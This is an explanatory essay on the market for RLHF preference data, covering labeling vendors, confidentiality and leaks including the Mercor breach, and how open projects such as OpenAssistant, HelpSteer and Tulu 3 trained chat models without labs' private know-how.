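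Scale was already managing annotators for OpenAI's 2019 project, although the same article dates the companies' work on RLHF to about 2021. Scale's checks on the 2019 project missed the annotators' habit of rewarding copied summaries, but it has had years to improve since then.

Surge AI's tutorial *An Illustrated Guide to Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* explains the usual training steps, says that language-model companies use Surge's platform for these steps, and dismisses unnamed competitors as "body shops". It doesn't compare Surge's data with anyone else's. Vendors' customer lists deserve some caution, because Lambert says that some vendors have named companies they had never worked with.

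The evidence that Turing, a staffing company, contributed to OpenAI's models comes partly from OpenAI's side. In early 2022 Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, went to OpenAI to offer software engineers and met researchers who wanted data instead. They asked him to have programmers complete specific tasks so that OpenAI could train its next model on the results. A former OpenAI employee told Semafor that Turing's work played an important role in the leap to ChatGPT. This is better evidence than a sales page, but the employee is anonymous, and the programmers produced code for a model to learn from rather than comparisons of model responses.

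The best independent evidence comes from Meta, a customer of these vendors. In the Llama 2 paper, Touvron and colleagues reported that demonstrations from different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different performance in the finished model. Meta set aside millions of examples from public datasets and got better results from 27,540 collected through vendors.

The differences Meta found between vendors support the vendors' claim that the choice of vendor matters, but a buyer can't use them to choose one. Meta didn't name the vendors or publish scores, and the differences could have come from the annotators, the instructions or the quality checks. Meta concluded that buyers must inspect the data themselves. When its researchers compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own, the model's were often just as good, so Meta shifted its annotation effort toward having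 people compare answers.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子, which gives a rough idea of what customers pay for a vendor's own skill. At that rate, about $167,000 of a $500,000 contract would cover recruiting, software, management and profit. A lab could save some of that by hiring annotators directly, but it would then have to find work for them between rounds.

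### How secrecy works

Much of the secrecy depends on telling annotators very little. Scale reportedly uses code names for large technology companies, so its freelancers often don't know whose model they are training. The same was true of Katya at Mercor. An annotator who doesn't know the customer can't tell a competitor what that customer is doing, unless the chatbot's output reveals its name. But annotators also can't ask the customer what a rule means. Most of the workers in the feature that 凤凰网 translated asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, which also limits what the public learns from them.

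Contracts also restrict the buyer. When Lambert worked at Hugging Face, the company was buying comparisons similar to OpenAI's and Anthropic's to share with other researchers, but the default terms prohibited publishing the data. In *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, his Interconnects account of that work, he compares dealing with a data vendor to buying a sandwich from a shop that then tells you whether you may eat it. He writes that legal discussions delayed some releases and stopped others.

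The vendors' position makes commercial sense. A team that can download a good dataset for free has less reason to order a similar one, and rivals could study the published data for faults. Lambert suggests that labs could avoid the problem by collecting data in-house, but admits that they often lack the time and money.

Lambert is also sure that the Llama 2 team wanted to share its training data and that lawyers refused. He didn't work at Meta, so this is an informed guess. But it suggests that a clause in a purchase contract sometimes keeps a lab from releasing data its researchers would happily publish, so a lab's data can be private without containing a valuable secret.

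### Shared vendors and staff moves

Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer labs such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Turing counts nearly every major model developer as a client. A confidentiality clause can forbid a vendor's project manager from sending one lab's guidelines to another, but the manager will probably still remember that annotators kept misreading a certain kind of rule, or that long answers took twice as long to compare as planned.

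Turing is the clearest documented case of know-how spreading this way. Before OpenAI's request, it mainly supplied engineers. Adam D'Angelo, who invests in Turing and sits on OpenAI's board, told Semafor that Turing seemed to have learned from this first business how to manage large numbers of contractors, which prepared it for a much larger market. OpenAI's orders helped Turing build a skill that it now sells to OpenAI's competitors, though nobody has accused it of passing on OpenAI's documents.

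People who leave labs also take knowledge with them. Li Kuan worked on training and training data for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, before founding the data company UniPat. In September 2026, UniPat was reportedly in talks to raise about $300 million, with Alibaba leading the round and its rival Tencent taking part. If UniPat sells to both, Tencent could benefit from what Li learned at Alibaba without seeing any of Alibaba's documents.

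In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling, who had joined Mercor the month before. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for dealing with a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. If the allegation is true, Mercor gained an advantage in winning contracts, but nothing in that description suggests that it learned how to collect better comparisons.

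Public tutorials reveal much less than staff do. The steps in Surge AI's guide were already in OpenAI's papers, and readers who want to know about quality control have to contact Surge. The guidelines that Surge accidentally left online were far more informative because they contained rulings on difficult requests. That exposure is proven, but no one has shown that a competitor used the guidelines.

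### Meta's investment in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale. Fortune (2025) gives the price as $14.3 billion, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) rounds it to about $15 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta with a small group of colleagues to work on "superintelligence". Scale said it would remain independent and substantially expand its business with Meta.

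Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so they don't entitle Meta to direct Scale or to look at other customers' projects. The staff moves to Meta were probably the greater risk. Wang had run a company that labeled data for Google and OpenAI, and he could remember what kinds of data they had been ordering without any files.

Competitors reacted quickly. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Google began moving work worth about $200 million a year to other vendors, and Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also pulled back. Particle News reported that OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale to preserve a variety of vendors, but Business Insider reported that OpenAI had paused the work.

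These reactions are evidence that customers feared a leak. Particle News describes a concern that Meta *could* gain access to confidential datasets, but none of these accounts shows that it did. The customers didn't need proof, because they could avoid the risk by changing vendors. But changing vendors also spreads know-how. A lab that moves a project from Scale to Labelbox, Appen or Turing has to explain its guidelines to new managers, while Scale's managers still remember them.

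### The Mercor breach

The most serious documented security failure at a vendor began in March 2026, when hackers inserted malicious code into a version of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting programs to language models. The vendor, Mercor, was one of thousands of companies affected. It confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

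Meta suspended its work with Mercor, as TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) also reported. OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material.

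The evidence that the hackers obtained labs' methods is less clear. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says the exposed material "may be" the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The OECD's first entry is more definite that the breach exposed AI training information, but its summary is AI-generated. The screenshots are a reason to take the worry seriously, because a picture of an annotator's screen at work would probably include the task, the model's answers and perhaps the guidelines. If so, the software Mercor installed to supervise its workers also copied its customers' secrets.

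虎嗅网 puts the size of the leak at 4 terabytes. Size is a poor measure of how much know-how the leak contained, because video and screenshots take up a lot of space and guidelines take up almost none.

ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the breach may help explain why American labs are losing their advantage from specialized data. How much a thief would gain depends on the kind of data, because comparisons go out of date as models change, while an expert's rubric can score answers from any model. The breach is proven, but a transfer of know-how to a competitor is not, because none of these reports identifies a lab that trained on the stolen material.

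Mercor's other customers apparently found the risk tolerable or had no better vendor. Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor in July, but Mercor's monthly revenue had reached a rate of $2 billion a year by June. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion*.

### Sales to Chinese developers

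By late 2026, the argument had shifted from the risk of vendors losing confidential information to what they were choosing to sell to Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* describes how Appen, an older labeling company, also increasingly serves Chinese customers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

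Founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two of Mercor's competitors, publicly attacked the company over these sales. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. One percent of $2 billion is $20 million, or 4% of the Forbes estimate. If both figures are right, most of the Chinese labs' money goes to other vendors, and stopping Mercor's sales alone would change little.

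On 5 December 2026, Scale said publicly that it doesn't sell data to Chinese labs and has turned down revenue as a result. Fenkell (2026) argues in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it" and reveals where American AI is heading. Scale would benefit if its competitors lost customers, but two U.S. House committees had also recommended in November that Congress examine such sales.

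Fenkell's argument is strongest if a vendor resells a dataset that an American lab ordered. It is much weaker if the vendor has experts write new tasks for the Chinese customer. The customer then benefits from experience the vendor gained partly by working for American labs, but doesn't get those labs' data. Mercor has admitted to having Chinese customers, but not to reselling other labs' data. Confidentiality terms could forbid resale, but a ban on using experience would prevent a vendor from working for more than one lab.

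## Results of teams without the private know-how

Vendors and departing staff can carry know-how from one lab to another, but many teams have trained chat models without any lab's guidelines, annotators or collection history. Their results are the closest thing to a test of how much that knowledge mattered. A clean test would take the untuned model behind ChatGPT and replace only OpenAI's preference data, but OpenAI never released that model, so only OpenAI could run this test. The results of each outside project therefore reflect a different starting model, and often a different training method, as well as different data.

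### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant relied on more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote messages as both the user and the assistant and ranked alternative replies to the same message. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) released about 153,000 human-written messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings and the guidelines the volunteers followed.

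The project's contributors were volunteers, so it couldn't cut their pay for bad work and used points and public leaderboards instead. Volunteers earned much of the credit for a reply only after others had judged it, and they lost points for spam. A "Trollboard" listed the people whose messages had drawn the most reports and down-votes, so the few moderators knew where to look first. These checks did not make the group representative. Among contributors who gave their demographics in a survey, 89% were male and the median age was 26.

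The researchers trained several open language models on the conversations and compared them with ChatGPT. The Elo rating in the table comes from head-to-head contests between chatbots.

| Model | Elo rating | OpenAI's evaluation set | Programming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B, imitating top-ranked conversations | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA 30B, imitation only | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
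| LLaMA 30B, after RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The Falcon model beat ChatGPT on the Elo rating and lost badly on everything else. Much of the gap in programming probably comes from the underlying models, since ranking can't teach a model a programming language it hardly knows. The two LLaMA rows are more informative about the preference data. RLHF raised the Elo rating by 89 points, which implies that the newer model would win about 63% of contests with the older one, but the programming score fell.

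Kilcher and colleagues admitted that RLHF had not given them the large, uniform gains that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. They suspected that their ranking data was the cause. OpenAI's annotators had ranked answers written by OpenAI's model, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, because the project was already collecting those rankings to filter spam. The researchers had not yet tested this explanation. If it is right, OpenAssistant's most serious mistake was to depart from a step that OpenAI had published.

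### NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA used about 1,000 paid annotators in the United States, engaged through Scale AI, and published its method in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The annotators rated two answers to each of 10,681 prompts from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points.

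Annotators' agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, at 0.465 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. NVIDIA and Scale then clarified how to rate awkward cases, such as answers to unclear prompts. Scale had at least two people review every annotation and removed annotators who kept disagreeing with the rest. Agreement rose to 0.706, and to 0.791 after NVIDIA deleted the pairs that annotators still disagreed on. Some of this rise occurred because NVIDIA kept only the three ratings that agreed best.

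The researchers and Scale discarded about half of all annotations. If three ratings remained for each answer, NVIDIA paid for roughly 12 ratings for each pair of answers it kept. OpenAI's summarization team had usually bought one per pair.

The researchers compared four datasets by training the same untuned model, Llama 3 70B, on each. They scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers.

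| Training data | Judges | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI annotators, at least three per answer | 88.8% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 79.1% |
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | Anthropic's crowd workers | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer, NVIDIA's first version | 200 annotators, one per answer | 66.1% |

Anthropic's data did worse than the volunteers' data, even though Anthropic was a lab with private know-how. The answers in it came from Anthropic's 2022 models, so this is more evidence that comparisons become less useful over time. NVIDIA's result improved by almost 23 points between its two versions, which share a rating format and closely related guidelines. But NVIDIA changed the answers and prompts as well as the checks, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the extra annotators.

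The researchers then trained chat models from the same untuned Llama 3 70B, first by imitation and then with the HelpSteer2 ratings or the reward model. They compared these models with Llama 3 70B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 70B, and with a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, imitation only | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
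| NVIDIA, best result after preference training | 8.28 | 33.2 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 34.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 8.12 | 30.2 | 37.9 |

All three tests use a version of GPT-4 to judge the answers. NVIDIA's best results come from three different models, so no single model achieved all the scores in its row. Wang and colleagues say they used about 1% as much data as Meta, which had reported 10 million examples for imitation and preference training together. That is impressive, but the preference data contributed only a small part of the performance. The model trained only to imitate answers already beat GPT-4 on two of the three tests.

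NVIDIA had also asked the annotators which answer they preferred. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released 7,118 of these comparisons and used them to train Meta's next chat model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The result depended almost entirely on the training algorithm:

| Method | Arena Hard |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.7 |
| DPO | 52.6–52.9 |
| PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT | 58.6 |
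| REINFORCE | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024, for comparison | 79.3 |

REINFORCE is a simple training method from 1992. In NVIDIA's version, the chat model writes four answers to a prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the average of the other three. If the scores are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the best answer is 2.67 above the average of the others, so training makes it more likely. The worst is 2.67 below and becomes less likely. The two answers that scored 1 match the average of the others, so training doesn't push them either way.

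A team that had bought these comparisons and used DPO would have ended up slightly below where it started, and might well have concluded that its annotators were bad. The 85.0 should also be discounted somewhat, because the model's answers became 27% longer and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which is generally considered weaker than GPT-4o. But length can't explain the whole result, because the model also matched GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length.

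*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected to cover harder subjects, using more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied annotators for general, scientific and programming prompts, and the company Translated supplied those for other languages. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and programmers needed work experience. They could search the web but not use a language model, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

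Training on the English part of this data raised another of Meta's chat models from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard. The same chat model reached 80.7 with the reward model from the previous dataset, so the new comparisons may account for some of the six-point difference. However, the English reward model was strongly biased toward long answers. It picked the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was long. If GPT-4 Turbo has the same bias, the Arena Hard score is too high.

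NVIDIA's two highest scores have a larger limitation as evidence about know-how, because both models started from chat models that Meta had already tuned on its own human comparisons. The scores show that a few thousand careful judgments can greatly improve a good chat model, but a team starting without one would have had more work to do.

### AI feedback

Many teams avoid annotators altogether by using AI feedback, in which a language model compares or rates the answers and the team trains on its judgments as it would on a person's. This removes the recruiting, the screening and the six-week contract. It also removes much of the tacit knowledge from the guidelines, because all the team's instructions to the model are in the prompt, whereas annotators can ask in a chat room what a rule means. Anyone with the prompt and the same model can repeat the work.

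*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is an early large example. The researchers gathered 63,967 prompts from public collections and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, they gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, showed it all four answers at once, and asked for its reasons. This produced about 340,000 pairs.

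They tested reward models trained on this data against people's choices in older datasets. WebGPT, in the last column, is an OpenAI dataset of answers written with the help of web search.

| Reward model | Anthropic's helpfulness data | OpenAI's summaries | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratings only | 66.7% | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4's ratings plus human comparisons | 71.0% | 74.0% | 65.2% |
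| Meta's Llama 2 reward model | 72.0% | 75.5% | Not reported |

Adding human comparisons produced large gains in every column except the last, WebGPT, where the gain was 0.1 points. The added data included training examples from Anthropic and the summarization project but none from WebGPT, so the human labels seem to have taught the reward model mostly what those particular annotators liked. Meta's reward model remained ahead, but it was more than five times as large.

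*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, updated this method with GPT-4o as the judge and newer models writing the answers. The team trained its smaller model on 271,409 pairs and its larger one on 334,302. For each pair, the team used the highest-rated of four answers as the winner and a random lower-rated answer as the loser.

The Tülu team also tested on-policy data by building three sets of answer pairs from the same prompts. One used only other models' answers, one put an answer from Tülu's own model in every pair, and one mixed the two. Including Tülu's own answers improved the average result. This is a fairly weak version of the on-policy idea, since the other answer still came from a different model, but the result supports what Anthropic and Meta had been doing. Collecting on-policy data also takes much less effort with an AI judge, which can label a new batch without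 anyone booking annotators weeks ahead.

Other choices mattered more than the attention given to judges would suggest. When the *Tulu 3* team used five different models as the judge on the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting chat models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. When it varied the settings of one training algorithm on the UltraFeedback pairs, the average ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, compared with 55.7 before training. Adding new prompts helped, but making six times as many pairs from the same prompts did not. *Tulu 3* includes all these settings, so other teams don't have to find them again.

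The team took existing datasets, including the human-labeled HelpSteer2, kept the prompts, and replaced the answers and judgments. Chat models trained on the new versions were better. This doesn't necessarily mean that human judges are worse, because the new answers came from newer models and might have helped just as much if people had judged them.

### People checking, models labeling

*Skywork-Reward-V2* divides the work between people and models. Its makers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, many of them with labels of doubtful quality, and built a procedure for deciding which to trust:

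1. People check a small set of pairs.
2. The team tests its current reward model on that set.
3. Software looks for unchecked pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes. It retrieves eight for each wrong prediction, and fewer for a right one if the reward model was confident.
4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. It then used the reward models and language models to sort the rest, and kept 26 million in all. Many of the discarded pairs had the winner and loser swapped. Adding those back with the order reversed raised the best reward model's average on seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6.

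Even without that step, the reward model scored far higher than GPT-4o (70.4) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.8) used as judges. But these tests measure judging, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models with high scores on such tests can be poor at training a chat model.

The most useful experiment for the question of know-how concerns the human checks. In the first of the eight rounds, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering them with people improved it by 2.3. A second experiment varied what the people had in front of them:

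| Help given to annotators | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting point) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 |

People who only read two answers and chose one added 0.4 points. The three sets of pairs in this experiment could alone produce differences of up to 0.6 points, so this gain is not evidence that unaided annotators helped. Nearly all the benefit of human judgment came from the instructions and tools given to annotators.

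This is probably the strongest evidence from any open project that collection know-how matters. An outside team worked out this know-how for itself and described it. However, the team tested this only on the first round, because repeating the whole procedure without people would have taken too long. The annotators could also consult leading language models, so some of the "human" improvement may have come from those models.

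### The borrowed-knowledge objection

OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on its annotators' judgments of what makes a good answer. If those annotators spent months learning to mark down answers that accept a false premise, GPT-4 will probably mark such answers down too. A team that uses GPT-4 to judge its data then benefits from OpenAI's guidelines without reading them. On this view, projects like UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 used the private know-how indirectly by paying for GPT-4's judgments, so their results don't show that it was unnecessary.

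Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found signs of this borrowing in an earlier Skywork reward model, whose training data included pairs that GPT-4 had judged. They compared it with their own reward model on the hardest part of RewardBench. Skywork's model led by at most 2.2 points where people had chosen the correct answers, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had chosen them. It had apparently learned GPT-4's preferences, including some that people don't share.

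The same comparison also weakens the objection, because NVIDIA's reward model used preference data from people and still predicted human judgments almost as well as Skywork's. Whatever Skywork's model got from GPT-4 added about two points at most with human judges. It would add much more on a chatbot test judged by GPT-4, which is how most open projects measure success.

A team that replaces GPT-4 with an open model still relies on another company's private data. In the Tülu team's comparison of judges, GPT-4o's labels led to an average of 57.3 and those of Llama 3.1 405B to 57.2, so a team could do without OpenAI's models with almost no drop in the average. But while anyone can download Llama's weights, nobody outside Meta has the human comparisons behind them.

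Newer recipes have the same problem. *RightDiff* (November 2026) uses the open model Qwen3.5-397B to compare pairs of answers. The model lists the differences, writes criteria without seeing the answers, checks each answer against them and then gives a verdict. The researchers discard any verdict that contradicts the public dataset's existing label. *RightDiff* therefore relies on the work of Alibaba, which trained Qwen, and of whoever labeled the public data, some of which people had checked.

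Human labels can also depend on borrowed know-how. NVIDIA published its guidelines, but Scale AI recruited the annotators, trained them and ran much of the quality control, and Scale had worked for OpenAI since 2019. The 2025 data hints at Scale's influence. Scale's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's often rated one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may train people, perhaps unintentionally, to judge more strongly. Easier prompts could also explain the difference. Either way, another team could copy NVIDIA's guidelines and still get different data from a different vendor.

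One of NVIDIA's side experiments comes closer to a test that uses nothing from a finished chat model. NVIDIA had trained its HelpSteer2 chat models to imitate answers that came mostly from other chat models, its own and one from the French company Mistral. In the side experiment, the researchers replaced these answers with OpenAssistant's conversations, which volunteers had written. They then trained the model further using the HelpSteer2 reward model, which they had built from an untuned model and human ratings.

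| Model | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating OpenAssistant's volunteers | 6.75 | 9.8 |
| The same, with help from the HelpSteer2 reward model | 7.44 | 19.2 |
| Imitating mostly model-written answers | 7.96 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 8.12 | 37.9 |

The human ratings doubled the Arena Hard score, but only to about half of GPT-4's. Replacing the volunteers' conversations with model-written answers closed the gap without any comparisons. This suggests that open teams borrowed more from other models through the answers they imitated than through the judgments they trained on. Good paid writers could do better than volunteers, however, so a team that had hired them for its demonstrations might have needed to borrow much less.

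Nearly all the open projects used a model made by somebody who had already worked out how to collect good preference data, so they can't show that nobody had to. This borrowing hardly matters to whether a competitor had to work it out again, since a competitor can borrow too. The labs' main defense against that is legal. Wang and colleagues note that providers' terms forbid using their models' output to develop competing models. Breaking those terms is a real risk for a company and a smaller one for a university.

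### Why labs still pay people

The labs' own behavior is hard to explain if a few thousand careful comparisons or a well-written prompt is enough. Meta had the same public datasets as everyone else but still commissioned 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no information in Meta's later work about how it combined the two kinds of data.

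Spending on people has grown since then. Mercor alone was paying 30,000 contractors in August 2026. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be unlikely to keep hiring human specialists if their own models, the strongest available, could do the work equally well.

That argument has some force, because these labs can use their best models as judges more cheaply than anyone else. But large budgets also pay for things that the open projects' tests don't measure. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, and told annotators to flag unsafe material instead of teaching the model how to respond to it. Meta needed code, other languages and safety training for a product. NVIDIA also paid people partly because it wanted a dataset that companies could use without breaching OpenAI's terms.

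The work has also changed. Lambert writes that the other main uses of human data today are writing prompts and setting tasks at the limit of what models can do. A lawyer who spends a day on a rubric for a merger agreement is doing work that no InstructGPT annotator did, so the lawyer's fee is weak evidence of the value of the original recipe for chat. Much of the growth at companies like Mercor comes from this kind of work.

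OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily, however, still rate answers to ordinary ChatGPT requests, which is close to what its annotators did in 2022. OpenAI could have a model do this, and presumably does for most conversations, so it must think that people still add something. The contractors may be teaching the model, or checking that the AI judges haven't drifted away from what users want.

The lack of a fully open equivalent is weaker evidence for the value of the know-how than it first appears. Lambert states that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and its collection methods. This is true of recent competitive models, but OpenAssistant released its models, data, code and guidelines in 2023. Open teams have had little reason to repeat that effort, because AI feedback is cheaper and vendors' contracts often forbid publication.

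Lambert says that the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest chat models is unknown. A lab that uses people for half its comparisons has a very different need for annotation know-how from one that uses them for 1%, even if both spend the same amount on experts.
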